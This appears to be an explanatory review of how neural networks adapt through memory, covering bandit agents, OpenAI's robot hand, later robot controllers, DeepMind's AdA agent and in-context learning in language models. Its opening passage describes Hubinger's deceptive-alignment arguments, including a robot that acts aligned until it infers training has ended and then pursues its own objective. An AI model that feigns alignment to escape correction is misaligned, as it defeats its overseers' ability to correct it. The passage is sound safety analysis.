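Hubinger thought that deceptive alignment might be the default result of some kinds of training, although he called the reasoning speculative. One of his arguments was that a corrigible model whose objective points to slightly the wrong thing will keep pursuing it, like a duckling that has imprinted on a human. A deceptive model, by contrast, has a reason to correct its mistakes about the training objective, because they could lead the optimiser to change the model.

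Hubinger illustrates another argument, about the number of possible objectives, with an analogy from his colleague Buck Shlegeris. In it, God selects people for how well they follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he shares God's aims, Martin Luther because he wants to do whatever the Bible says, and Blaise Pascal because he wants to go to heaven. Very few sets of aims would make someone like Jesus or Luther, but a person with almost any aims could reason like Pascal. Likewise, many different objectives could give a model a reason to behave well in training.

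Neither argument requires the information to be in the model's short-term memory. Facts about its training could be stored in its weights instead.

A third argument, from Hubinger and colleagues, is that a model can save space by "looking for information in its environment during each run" instead of storing the whole training objective. An internally aligned model has to carry the full objective in its weights, so training that favours compact models may favour corrigible or deceptive ones. Both get the same saving, so this isn't a reason to expect deception over corrigibility. A deceptive model also has to use computation to work out the training objective and look for chances to abandon it, which leaves less time for the task.

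Rafael Harth's explainer *Inner Alignment* (2020) makes explicit the assumption that processing input doesn't directly modify the model's objective. Whether this holds for the bandit agent depends on how we describe its objective. If the objective is "pull arm 2", a new payment changes it, but if the objective is "collect reward", the payment changes only the agent's belief about where the reward is. The experiments don't support one description over the other, so they can't show that a network has a stable objective separate from its memory.

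Memory matters most for the timing of deception. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a robot that can go to corner A or corner B in each of five episodes. Training rewards going to A, but the robot's own objective is to reach B as often as possible. The optimiser can change the robot only during the first two episodes. If the robot goes to B in the first episode, the optimiser changes the robot's objective to A, and the robot reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice and then switches to B, it reaches B three times.

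To do this, the robot has to know which episode it is in. Its weights can't provide that information, because good behaviour in training leaves them unchanged, so it must come from memory or from the current input. Without it, the robot could still gamble by going to B with some probability p each time. Its average number of visits to B would be

p + p(1 − p) + 3p(1 − p)²

The best choice of p is 5/9, which gives about 1.13 visits. Knowing when training has ended therefore adds almost two visits in this example. Without that knowledge, deception is barely better than going straight to B.

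The example also assumes that the robot's objective covers all five episodes. Filan asked how training could produce such an objective, since the optimiser adjusts the weights before any results from later episodes are available. Hubinger replied that this depends on how the model generalises. A model that has learned to collect red objects might also try to collect them in later episodes once it discovers that those episodes exist, because training gives it no reason to treat them differently. He called this argument "very hand-wavy" and the question open. His argument was firmer for methods that select models by their results over many episodes, because these methods can directly reward a model for influencing later episodes. One example is population-based training, which keeps and modifies the most successful of a group of models.

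Hubinger and colleagues treat memory that survives from one episode to the next as an important special case, because a model could use it to build up an understanding of the training objective faster than the optimiser corrects the model's own objective. The bandit experiments offer no evidence on whether this happens, because their recurrent agents were trained on rewards within one episode and their state was then reset. Resets would stop a model from carrying this understanding between episodes, though it could still work out its situation afresh in each one from its inputs and the knowledge in its weights. If its memory lasted longer in deployment than in training, the model could also infer that training had ended.

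## A robot hand that adjusts to its own mechanics (2019)

The bandit agents were trained and tested only in simulation. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) at the AI company OpenAI also trained a network entirely in simulation, but then used it to control a real five-fingered hand. Ordinary software worked out which faces of the cube to turn, and the network had to carry out the moves without dropping the cube. Each move was either a rotation, which was a quarter turn of the top face, or a flip, which turned the whole cube to bring another face to the top.

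Training took about 13,000 years of simulated practice, far more than any physical hand could provide. But friction, slack in the tendons and the delay between a command and the resulting movement all differ somewhat between a real hand and any simulation of it. The researchers had also only roughly matched the simulated cube to a real one. A network that relied on the simulator's exact physics would probably fail on the real hand.

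### Turning one task into many

The researchers dealt with this through domain randomisation, giving the simulator different properties in each training episode. They varied the cube's size and mass, the friction, the delays, the strength of the motors and gravity, which ranged from 6 to 14 m/s² (it is 9.8 on Earth). The goal stays the same, but the best way to move the fingers changes between episodes, so one task becomes a large family of tasks, as with the coins of varying bias.

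A simplified example shows why memory helps. Suppose a finger joint moves either the full distance commanded or only half of it, with equal probability, and the goal is to move it 10 degrees. A network without memory must give the same first command in both cases. The command with the lowest average squared error is 12 degrees, which moves the joint by either 12 degrees or 6. A second command can correct the error, but the network will repeat it at the start of every new movement. A network with memory can identify the joint type from the result of the first movement, and then command 10 or 20 degrees.

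OpenAI's network had an LSTM layer with 1,024 units and chose a new action every 0.08 seconds. Its inputs were the current goal and noisy estimates of where the fingertips and the cube were. Unlike the 2016 agents, it did not receive the reward as an input. It also did not receive the physical properties, so it had to infer them from how the fingers and cube moved.

Very wide ranges make training hard to start, so the researchers widened them gradually. Each range began as a single value based on measurements of the real robot. A program then repeatedly set one property to the edge of its range and counted how many goals the network achieved. It widened the range slightly if the network averaged at least 20 goals over 240 such tests, and narrowed it if the average was 10 or fewer. By the end of training, the simulated cubes were between 49 and 66 millimetres wide.

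Akkaya and colleagues suggested that such a network learns to adapt because it lacks the capacity to memorise a separate solution for every version of the task. Limited capacity may affect how a network adapts, but it isn't needed to explain why it adapts. With only two kinds of joint, a network could easily store both solutions, but it would still need its memory to choose between them.

### Interfering with the memory and the physics

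To test whether the network adapted, the researchers ran 10,000 simulated trials that consisted only of flips, up to 50 in a row. Each trial counts as one episode here, because the memory normally lasts from the first flip to the last. The first flip took the longest, and the average time then fell by about 1.6 seconds, to about 4 seconds per flip. The network was also more likely to fail on early flips than on later ones.

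A falling time alone is weak evidence of adaptation, because each trial began with the cube in a random and possibly awkward position. The researchers therefore interfered with further trials after the 10th flip and again after the 30th, in three ways:

| Intervention | What stayed the same | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Wiping the LSTM's state | The physics and the cube's position | Whether the network was using information from earlier flips |
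| Drawing new physical properties | The state and the cube's position | What happens when that information is out of date |
| Disabling a random joint | The state and most of the physics | Whether the network can adjust to damage |

Flips became slower immediately after a wipe, then sped up again. The wipe changed only the network's state, so that state must have held something useful. The slowdown was smaller than the one at the start of a trial, and failures stayed close to zero. By the tenth flip the hand had worked the cube into a convenient position, which the wipe didn't disturb. Some of the original 1.6 seconds therefore came from awkward starting positions.

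Wiping the network's state erases everything in it, including any trace of how the cube was moving a moment earlier, so it can't show which information mattered. Changing the physics is a more specific test. Flips again slowed after the change and then recovered, as they should if the network was revising an estimate of the physics.

Failures rose more after the physics changed than after the network's state was wiped. Akkaya and colleagues think the network kept making movements that suited the old physics, much as the coin counter made poor forecasts when someone swapped the coin without clearing the counts. Another possible cause is that the new physics was harder on average. Trials with very difficult physics would often have failed before the tenth flip, while the new properties came from the full range. Changing the physics and wiping the state together would help separate these explanations,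 but the researchers report no such test.

When a joint stopped working partway through a trial, the failure rate jumped and then gradually fell. For comparison, the researchers ran trials in which a joint was broken from the start. The network improved over all 50 flips in those trials, and its performance when a joint broke later never quite reached the same level.

Akkaya and colleagues offer two explanations, neither of which they tested. The state might have become "locked in" to information about an intact hand, leaving it less able to change. Or the network might simply have needed more time, since the comparison trials included at least ten earlier flips with the broken joint. Wiping the state when the joint breaks would test the first explanation, and comparing the two groups after equal numbers of flips with a broken joint would test the second. If the first joint stayed broken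 when the second intervention came, the hand also had an extra broken joint for the last 20 flips.

Even hands with a joint broken from the start never performed as well as intact ones. The network may have adapted imperfectly, or the damaged hand may have been unable to do better.

### How failures can look like learning

The researchers averaged the times only over trials that reached all 50 flips. Otherwise, a network that never adapted could appear to improve.

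Suppose half the simulated hands take 4 seconds per flip and never drop the cube. The other half take 8 seconds and have a 20% chance of dropping it after each flip. The first flip takes 6 seconds on average. Only 11% of the slower hands are still running at the eleventh flip, so the average falls to 4.4 seconds, although no hand has become faster. Timing the same set of trials from beginning to end removes this effect, but the times then describe only the successful trials, which probably had easier physics than the rest.

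The failure rates had to include the unsuccessful trials, so they lack this protection. In the example, the chance of dropping the cube falls from 10% after the first flip to about 2% after the eleventh, again without any adaptation. The drop in failures over OpenAI's ordinary trials is therefore weaker evidence of adaptation than the drop in times.

### Reading physical properties from the state

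Akkaya and colleagues also checked whether the LSTM's state contained information about the physics. They trained a small separate network to predict from the state whether a property, such as the cube's size, was above or below its average. They then tested this predictor on simulated hands and cubes with newly sampled properties.

At the start of an episode, the predictions were little better than guesses. Within a few seconds, accuracy rose to over 80% for the cube's size but only 50–60% for its mass. This difference makes sense if the state mainly holds information useful for the task, since a larger cube makes the faces harder to turn than a heavier one does. In an easier task, tossing a solid block to turn it over, the state held more information about mass.

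A finer test divided the possible sizes into eight equal ranges. With all eight equally likely, the uncertainty is 3 bits. This uncertainty fell by about 0.9 bits in less than five seconds and then levelled off at about 2 bits, equivalent to four equally likely ranges. The researchers took this as a sign that the network stores only as much as it needs. But the predictor might have missed some of the stored information, or the movements might not have revealed the size any more precisely.

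Cube size was easier to predict from the states of networks trained with wider randomisation. For four versions of the block-turning network, trained on increasingly wide ranges, the prediction accuracy was 68%, 75%, 79% and 83%. The versions with wider ranges had also trained for longer, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of randomisation from that of training time.

These results fit the idea that the hidden state acts as a belief about the task. On their own, they don't show that the network uses the information, and the researchers report no comparison with an untrained LSTM, whose state can also be surprisingly informative. The evidence for adaptation is stronger because wiping the state made the network slower.

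### Results on the real hand

In the physical tests, the hand started with a solved cube and had to scramble it with a fixed sequence of 26 rotations and 17 flips. Doing so is about as hard as solving a cube scrambled that way. Each version of the network had ten attempts. Cameras always tracked the cube's position, but in most tests sensors inside the cube measured the angles of its faces.

| Training | Source of face angles | Average moves completed | Reached half | Completed all |
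|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand, two weeks | Sensors | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Ranges widened automatically, two weeks | Sensors | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Ranges widened automatically, several months | Sensors | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| The same network as in the row above | Cameras | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

The best result comes from two complete successes in ten attempts, with a specially built cube. The table is evidence that a network trained in simulation can work on a real hand, and that long training with wide randomisation helps. It doesn't show how much the memory contributed, because every version had an LSTM and the researchers wiped its state only in simulation.

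The researchers noticed that the real hand seemed more likely to drop the cube early in an attempt, or after struggling with one face for a while. They suggest that the network's recurrent state did not yet hold information about the cube's properties early on, and had lost it during the struggle with one face. The hand also managed several moves when it wore a rubber glove, when some of its fingers were tied together, and when someone poked the cube with a toy giraffe. The researchers did not measure any of these effects.

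### How robots adapt with fixed weights in 2025 and 2026

Many later robots use a method called rapid motor adaptation. One network compresses the robot's recent movements into a short list of numbers, and another uses this list to choose actions. *Continual Robot Policy Learning via Variational Neural Dynamics* (2026) describes a related system for a four-rotor drone, in which a recurrent network estimates the wind from recent flight. This lets the drone recover from familiar disturbances in about one second, while refitting a model of the disturbance takes about five times as long.

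Other robots use transformers with a longer memory. Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025), in *LocoFormer*, trained one network on about 100,000 randomly generated robot bodies with legs or wheels. The network can use up to about 18 seconds of history, and it keeps its memory after a fall. In simulated tests on ten robots that were not in its training set, it covered on average 96% of the distance to a goal, compared with 37% for a recurrent network trained the same way.

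The same transformer then controlled real robots. When Liu and colleagues locked one knee of a four-legged robot, it began walking on the other three legs after two or three seconds. When they cut off a robot's lower legs, it took seven or eight seconds to find a way to walk on the stumps. A two-legged robot without working ankles fell on its first attempt but walked steadily by its third. These are individual demonstrations without success rates, but they involve much larger changes than switching to an unfamiliar cube.

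Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) used a version of OpenAI's memory-wiping test in *RopeFormer*, where a robot has to swing, twirl or whip a rope with unknown properties. In simulation, they compared the same trained network with its memory kept or wiped between attempts, using 384 ropes for each task. Keeping the memory improved later attempts, by an amount that depended on the rope and how much of it the network could observe. On a real humanoid robot with new ropes, the time to reach the target motion fell by about a third between the first and third attempts at swinging and twirling. In the whipping task, the average number of targets hit rose from 0.2 to 2.3 out of three.

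Wu and colleagues rewarded each attempt separately, so this network, unlike the bandit agents, earned no reward in training for actions that only helped on later attempts. It got its information from ordinary efforts to do the task. *Gated Memory Policy* (2026) sets a similar problem for a real robot arm, which has three attempts to slide an object with unknown friction into a marked area.

Some researchers doubt that a network can learn to use its history to handle every change. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) argues that rapid motor adaptation learns correlations between past movements and hidden properties but doesn't learn to predict the effects of actions. In *RoboAda*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue that such methods can handle only the kinds of variation that occurred in training. The three-legged robot is a partial counterexample, since none of the generated bodies had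 three legs, although they varied widely in other ways.

Zhang and colleagues leave the robot's network unchanged and adapt its commands with a separate program that compares them with the resulting movements. The program evaluates three explanations for any difference: nothing has changed, every command has a weaker or shifted effect, or the effect depends on the situation, such as carrying a load. If the arm moves only half as far as commanded, the program increases the next commands. In simulated tests with eleven kinds of physical change, this raised the average success rate of five robot networks from 27.8% to 62.9%. Engineers can read the program's estimates directly, whereas OpenAI had to train another network to look for physical properties in the LSTM's state.

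A robot can also use its memory to find out what it should do. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning for Robots*, distinguish this from learning how a body or object responds, and note that the two kinds of information can go out of date at different times. For example, a new tool may make a robot's force estimates useless without changing the order of assembly.

Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, published in August 2026, describes a robot model that can attempt a new task after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds in its context. Across ten short tasks, it succeeded 59% of the time with its weights fixed. Ten steps of further training on five minutes of demonstrations per task raised this to 83%, but that version had new weights and much more information about each task.

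## An agent that works out new tasks within minutes (2023)

OpenAI's robot hand had to cope with unfamiliar physics, but its task was always to turn a cube. Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, describe an agent that also had to find out how each new task worked. They built the agent, AdA (short for Adaptive Agent), at the AI company DeepMind and trained it much like the 2016 bandit agents, but on a far larger range of tasks.

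### A world with hidden rules

AdA acts in XLand 2.0, a simulated 3D world containing cubes, spheres and pyramids in three colours. It sees this world through a small first-person image. Each task has a goal, such as holding a black cube, and AdA earns reward while it meets the goal.

Each task can also have production rules, which determine what happens when objects meet. For example, a rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when the two come within a metre of each other. Some rules are dead ends that use up an object the agent needs. A task can hide a rule completely, or hide only the objects or the condition that trigger it.

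The possible goals and rules give at least 10^40 different tasks. For training, the researchers generated a pool of 25 billion tasks by combining 50,000 landscapes with 500,000 sets of goals and rules.

A trial lasts 10 to 40 seconds, and a training episode consists of one to six trials of the same task. The program returns all the objects to their starting places between trials, but it resets AdA's memory only when the episode ends, as with the bandit agents.

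AdA's memory is a Transformer-XL, a transformer that stores its internal activity from recent steps, 300 in this case, and applies attention to it. The stored activity contains some information about earlier steps, so each of the six layers can extend the memory's reach by 300 steps. The theoretical limit is 1,800 steps, or four minutes, which is the length of six 40-second trials.

### One task from first attempt to last

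Wrong Pair Disappears is a hand-made task that AdA did not encounter in training. The agent's goal is to hold a black cube, but the world has none at the start. One hidden rule creates a black cube from the right pair of objects, while another destroys objects needed to make it. The landscape makes the search harder because it limits the agent's view and has drops that the agent can't climb back up.

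In episodes of one or two trials, AdA tries combinations and either makes the cube or reaches a dead end. A dead end can ruin the rest of the trial, but the next trial starts with all the objects back in place and a record of the failure in AdA's memory. Once AdA has found the right pair, it collects the two objects more efficiently in later trials. With eight trials, its final score came close to that of a copy that the researchers had trained further on the hand-made tasks.

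As in the bandit problems, AdA's weights can store the general strategy of testing combinations, but its memory has to store which pair is right, because that differs between tasks. Every trial starts from the same arrangement, apart from the direction the agent faces, so the improvement can't come from a more convenient starting position, as some of the robot hand's improvement did.

### Test scores and human players

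Bauer and colleagues froze AdA's weights and tested it on 1,000 new tasks generated in the same way as the training tasks. They compared final-trial scores in episodes of 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13 trials. AdA improved with more trials on over 80% of the tasks. The gain from one trial to two was particularly large, but scores kept rising up to 13 trials, more than twice as many as in any training episode.

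In single-trial episodes, AdA did as well as an agent trained only on single trials, so training it to adapt had not made its first attempts worse. A separate version trained partly on two-player tasks adapted on almost 90% of new ones, and pairs of these agents learned to divide the work.

Scores stopped improving after 13 trials. The researchers then trained a smaller version on episodes of up to 24 trials and gave it a memory four times as long. This version continued to adapt in episodes lasting over half an hour. Extending the memory without lengthening the training episodes didn't help, because the network had not learned to use the extra capacity.

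For comparison, 100 people played 30 hand-made tasks after practising on 23 others. Each person played a given task in only one episode of one to eight trials, because the researchers couldn't reset a person's memory. Median scores rose with the number of trials for both people and AdA, and AdA's rose at least as steeply on most tasks.

The comparison measures how quickly people and AdA adapt to a new task, and leaves out AdA's five weeks of training on 64 specialised chips. The absolute scores are harder to compare. The human players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, but had much sharper images and unlimited time to read any visible rules before each trial.

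AdA failed some tasks that people could solve. In Spacer Tool, the player has to bring two objects together, but touching or lifting either one destroys it. The solution is to push them with a third object, but doing so was extremely rarely useful in training. The copy with further training also failed this task. AdA solved a delicate assembly task that people could not, probably because the controls were too demanding for them. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026) note in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* that AdA and people failed some of the same tasks.

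The researchers also let an expert control AdA's body during the first trial, while AdA's memory recorded what happened. This often helped with short tasks. In one, AdA tended to go to a black cube when the goal was a yellow one, but after a demonstration it went to the yellow cube. AdA had never trained on demonstrations, yet information in its memory had overcome a bias in its weights. It usually retained only part of a demonstration that involved three or more rules, and it could not solve Spacer Tool even after a human demonstration.

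The agent in the eleven-arm bandit accepted a low first reward in return for information, but AdA showed no sign of doing this. Its first-trial scores were the same in episodes of one trial and of eight, even though it received the number of remaining trials as an input. Bauer and colleagues suggest that not giving up early reward might be the best policy for these tasks. Alternatively, training may have discouraged early sacrifices by giving later rewards less weight.

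### Varied tasks, attention and a curriculum

Bauer and colleagues attribute AdA's adaptation to three ingredients: a large and varied set of tasks, a memory that uses attention, and a curriculum that selects suitable tasks during training. They tested each by training further agents:

| What they varied | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training tasks | 200 million or 25 billion | The larger pool gave higher scores, with a greater gain for the larger of two networks |
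| Reach of the memory | 600 to 4,200 steps | Longer memories gave higher scores, even when a shorter one could already cover the whole episode |
| Size of the transformer | 6 to 265 million weights | Larger networks scored higher, especially with more trials |

The benefits of larger networks were especially clear on the tasks where agents scored lowest, but larger networks also need more computation to run. Among networks compared at equal total computation, one with 57 million transformer weights did best.

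The variety of the tasks seems to matter as well as their number. When agents trained in a single empty room, enlarging the transformer beyond 42 million weights lowered their scores. When they trained on the same number of tasks across thousands of different landscapes, scores kept rising up to at least 75 million weights. But the two groups of agents had learned from different teachers early in training, which may explain part of the difference.

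The memory comparison used three networks of the same total size. The Transformer-XL did best. A plain recurrent network, built from the same kind of units as Duan and colleagues' bandit agent, did not adapt in this world. Adding attention over 64 of its past states, one from every eighth step, let it retrieve information from about the last minute and recovered most of the Transformer-XL's performance. Attention probably helped because it can look up a stored record directly, whereas a plain recurrent network has to preserve the result of an early experiment through hundreds of updates to its state.

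The curriculum was necessary because most randomly chosen tasks were too easy or too hard to be useful. If an agent scores zero whatever it does, for example, the rewards give the training algorithm no way to tell good actions from bad ones. The researchers tried two methods of selection:

- **No-op filtering** runs AdA ten times on a candidate task, alongside a policy that does nothing. It accepts the task if doing nothing works badly, AdA doesn't already succeed too often, and AdA's scores vary enough.
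- **Prioritised level replay** keeps an archive of 1,000 tasks on which AdA has the most left to learn, judging by its errors in predicting reward. It uses only the final trial, because large errors are normal while the agent is still exploring.

Both methods worked much better than random selection, and prioritised level replay did better in longer episodes. The selected tasks became more complex as AdA improved, although neither method selected for complexity directly. Hoppmann and Scholz think that other automatic curricula might have worked just as well.

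The largest networks also needed to learn from a smaller trained agent. When Bauer and colleagues trained a transformer with 265 million weights from scratch, it did worse than one with 23 million. It did better than the smaller one when, for the first four billion steps, it was also trained to match a small trained agent's choices.

### Later agents and unfamiliar kinds of task

*AMAGO-2* (2024) reports that agents with memory could already adapt to variations of familiar tasks, but that problems in training on many tasks at once limited their wider use. One problem was that tasks with larger rewards had more influence on training, so a game that awards thousands of points could outweigh one that awards a single point. The paper proposes a training target that doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards.

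A longer history can help a controller adapt to a robot's body. Liu and colleagues compared their walking controller with a transformer that had a much shorter memory but received a description of each robot's body. In simulation, the transformer covered 78% of the distance to a goal, while the controller covered 96% even though it had to infer the body's properties. Five seconds of practice before the test raised the controller's average to 98%. On an especially unstable two-legged robot, practice raised its score from 87% to 96%. Training this controller took about 500 times as much computation as training one for a single robot.

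Those robots had new bodies, but the task was still to move towards a goal. In *METTA*, Najar, Hasani and colleagues (2026) tested their agent on entire families of simulated robot-arm tasks absent from training. It succeeded more than half the time, beating the comparison agents by up to about 40 percentage points. This is good evidence that skills can transfer to unfamiliar kinds of task, but weaker evidence that the agent learned much during the test. It was given the goal's position, so it mainly had to recognise the type of task. Part of its memory is a small network that continues to train during use, and switching off this training made little difference on one of the two test sets.

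The memory mattered more in a maze that gave no reward until the agent reached the goal. Najar and colleagues' agent explored 45% of the maze over repeated attempts, compared with 25% and 33% for two transformer agents. One transformer covered exactly the same ground on successive attempts, and Najar and colleagues think this was because that transformer was hard to scale to such long histories.

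Training an agent on more environments doesn't guarantee that it will adapt to new ones. In *Towards Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Large Decision Models*, Kulak (2026) trained a single transformer to imitate specialised agents in about 3,000 environments, including video games, driving and financial trading. The transformer matched the specialists in about 1,000 of them, but it had trained on these environments, so it might have learned separate behaviour for each one. Kulak leaves open whether its abilities transfer to unfamiliar environments. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) uses a stricter test for language models, training them on some games, such as Minesweeper, and testing them on others, such as Mastermind.

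### When the rules change during an episode

AdA's tasks kept the same rules throughout an episode, so what the agent learned in the first trial was still true in the last. If the rules can change, old information may be misleading, as it was for the coin counter when someone swapped the coin without clearing the counts. An agent that keeps only its latest results adjusts sooner, but if the old rules return, it has to work them out again.

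Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, therefore argue that success on new tasks doesn't show that an agent can handle changes within a task. They recommend measuring how long an agent takes to recover after a change, for example until it earns 90% of what the best policy for the new conditions would earn. Tests should also include cases where the agent should discard old information and cases where it should reuse it. Otherwise an agent that always relies on recent evidence, or one that always relies on its whole history, could look more adaptable than it is.

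Recurrent networks can do better than transformers on tasks of this kind. In *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026) placed agents in a series of corridors. A signal at the start of each corridor indicates whether to turn left or right at the end, and each new signal replaces the last. In another task, coloured cubes jump to new positions, and in the hardest version the agent has to work out which cube moved without being shown its colour. LSTM agents were more reliable than transformers, which often failed once they had to replace old information. Shchendrigin and colleagues attribute this to the LSTM's forget gate, which can learn to clear an outdated signal. A transformer may keep both signals in its memory and has to learn which one to follow.

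This result is consistent with the failure of the plain recurrent network in XLand, because a design that suits one task can do poorly at another. The corridor task requires an agent to remember one left-or-right signal at a time, while an XLand task can require it to combine the results of several experiments with the layout of a landscape. *ALER* (2026) combines the two approaches, giving a recurrent network a separate set of memory slots that it can read and overwrite.

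Transformers can also handle some changes during use. Liu and colleagues locked the wheels of a four-legged robot while it was rolling, and its transformer controller switched to walking. When they unlocked the wheels, it went back to rolling. They had trained the controller with frequent disturbances, so it had practice responding to sudden changes. Its limited memory span may also have helped by automatically dropping outdated information.

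## Language models that adapt to the text in front of them

DeepMind's researchers had to generate billions of tasks to make AdA adapt, but language models get similar variety from ordinary text. During training they predict the next token in a huge collection of documents that differ in language, subject, format and purpose, so each document works much like an episode with its own task.

Suppose half the documents use British spelling throughout and half use American, and each contains ten words whose spelling differs between the two. A model that ignores the earlier text can at best give each spelling a probability of 1/2, for a loss of log 2 per word, or 6.93 in total. A model that identifies the spelling from the first of these words has a loss of log 2, or 0.69, on that word and almost nothing on the other nine. Training therefore favours weights that use "colour" near the start of a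 document to predict "favourite" later. It also favours weights that use patterns that are harder to infer, such as the rule connecting two columns of a list.

Language models can adapt to examples in their input while their weights stay fixed. This ability is usually called in-context learning, and OpenAI's GPT-3 made it widely known in 2020. A user could give GPT-3 a few English words with their French translations, add another English word, and often get the right translation. The title of OpenAI's paper called such models "few-shot learners".

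Current models use their context over much longer periods. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a Chinese model released in July 2026 that can read up to a million tokens at once. In one test, K3 and several rival models each had up to 24 hours to speed up programs for graphics chips by repeatedly measuring and rewriting them. In another, K3 worked alone for 48 hours on the design of a small chip. A measurement from the first hour of such a run can affect an edit many hours later if the measurement or a summary of it is still in the context.

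The surrounding software therefore strongly affects how well the model adapts. Moonshot trained K3 with its earlier reasoning kept in the context, and warns that its output may become highly unstable if the software does not pass that reasoning back. In a web research test, Moonshot compressed the context whenever it reached 300,000 tokens.

### Recognising a task or learning it

A language model may give better answers after seeing a few examples, but this doesn't show how it uses them. In 2020, the blogger nostalgebraist argued that GPT-3 probably used the sums in its prompt to recognize the document as an arithmetic exercise, then applied whatever ability it had gained in training, rather than learning arithmetic from the sums. Demski discussed this idea as "task location" and thought the boundary between it and learning was very fuzzy. For example, writing a Harry Potter parody relies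 heavily on prior knowledge but can still be a new task.

Some experiments support the recognition account. *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 study in which Min and colleagues replaced the labels in the examples with random ones and found that in-context learning still worked. A model that depended on the labels to learn the task should have done much worse. The paper also cites later evidence that larger models behave differently, so the result may not hold for every model.

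According to a second account, in-context learning is Bayesian inference about which task the model faces, as with the coin predictors. Recognition is a special case in which one familiar task fits the text so well that it gets nearly all the probability.

This account makes a testable prediction. After heads, tails, heads, the coin counter forecasts heads with probability 3/5. If the next toss is heads, its forecast rises to 4/6, and if it is tails, it falls to 3/6. The average of these, weighted by the current forecast, is 3/5 × 4/6 + 2/5 × 3/6 = 3/5, which equals the current forecast. A Bayesian forecaster always has this property, called the martingale property, because its current forecast already includes any change that could be expected on average.

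Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Falck, Wang and Holmes in which GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral failed a test of this kind. Chen and colleagues ran their own test on small transformers trained on bandits, letting each one generate thousands of possible continuations of a game and checking whether its average choice probabilities stayed the same. The transformers failed in all but two settings.

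Chen and colleagues rebuilt some of the transformers so that the order of events could not affect them, and these still failed, so sensitivity to order was not the main cause of the failures. However, a test with thousands of samples can detect very small departures, so failing it doesn't show that a model is far from Bayesian. Some of the transformers earned nearly as much reward as Thompson sampling, and the number predictions that Sarfati and colleagues studied in Llama 3.2 were close to the ideal. Bayesian inference may therefore be a good approximate description of what these models achieve without being the procedure they follow.

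### How attention can perform a learning step

On a third account, the model runs a learning algorithm inside its forward pass, the calculation that produces each output. A simple construction shows that attention can do this. Suppose the context contains pairs of numbers (x_i, y_i), where y_i = w × x_i for some unknown w, followed by a new number x_q. An ordinary learner could start with w = 0 and take one gradient step to reduce the squared error, ½ Σ (y_i − w x_i)². This gives w = η Σ y_i x_i, where η is the step size, so the prediction for x_q is

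w × x_q = Σ (η y_i) × (x_i × x_q)

An attention layer computes the same sum if the query is x_q and each example has key x_i and value η y_i. Each example then contributes its value multiplied by the match between its key and the query.

Take the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), with η = 0.1 and x_q = 3:

1. The first layer adds 0.2 × 3 and 0.4 × 6, which gives a prediction of 3. The right answer is 6.
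2. The same layer can make predictions for the two examples, 1 and 2, and subtract them from the correct answers. The remaining errors are 1 and 2.
3. A second layer uses these errors in place of y_i. It adds 0.1 × 3 and 0.2 × 6 to the prediction, raising it to 4.5.

Each further layer halves the remaining error. The network's own weights stay fixed, and the estimate of w is only implicit in the numbers passed between its layers.

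This construction uses linear attention, which omits the softmax, the step that makes the shares of attention add up to 1. Most language models include that step. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Attention*, proved a related result for softmax attention and temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning. The method estimates the value of each state, meaning the total reward that will follow it, with later rewards counting for less. It corrects its estimates using the error

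error = reward + γ × value of next state − value of current state

where γ is the discount applied at each step. In Xie and colleagues' construction, every layer performs one round of corrections:

new value of s = old value of s + Σ_k share_k × error_k

Here share_k is the attention that state s gives to the k-th recorded step. For example, suppose a process alternates between state A, which pays 1, and state B, which pays nothing, and γ is 1/2. The true values are 4/3 and 2/3. If each state gives all its attention to records of its own past visits, the estimates approach those values layer by layer:

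| Layers completed | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 0.625 |

The proof that the estimates converge requires more than (1 + γ)/2 of each state's attention to be on its own records. This threshold is 75% in this example and 95% if γ is 0.9.

To test whether training would produce this solution, Xie and colleagues trained a three-layer network on randomly generated tasks. Its weights came to closely resemble the construction, with positive signs for the reward and the next state's value and a negative sign for the current state's value. But the researchers had fixed some weights in advance to stop the network from overwriting its inputs, and the weights they show come from the point in training when the resemblance was strongest. The network also only estimated values and didn't choose actions.

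Evidence from large language models is less direct. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-32B a series of its earlier responses, each with a reward of 1 or 10. They examined 2,048 attention heads, the units that each compute attention separately. In 29% of them, attention to a response was correlated with its reward, compared with the 5% expected by chance. This correlation doesn't show that the heads computed an update like those above. If better responses tended to get higher rewards, some heads may have been responding to the text of the responses rather than the rewards.

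### Models that read their own attempts and rewards

A language model can also receive a record of its own attempts and their rewards, much as the bandit agents of 2016 did. Run and Ding count this as in-context reinforcement learning only if the model can use the record to improve its later decisions. Two groups of researchers disagree about how much the rewards contribute.

On most tasks, Song and colleagues gave models up to 50 attempts. Before each attempt, the model received the task, its earlier answers and a number labelled "Reward" for each answer or step. In the prompt, the researchers alternated between asking for something new and asking for the best possible answer.

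One task was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4.1 played the game and scored its own steps from 0 to 3, without receiving the true result. Within 50 attempts, it solved 90% of 100 problems at least once. It solved 49% with independent attempts and a perfect checker to pick out a correct answer, and 47% when it criticised its own answers in words.

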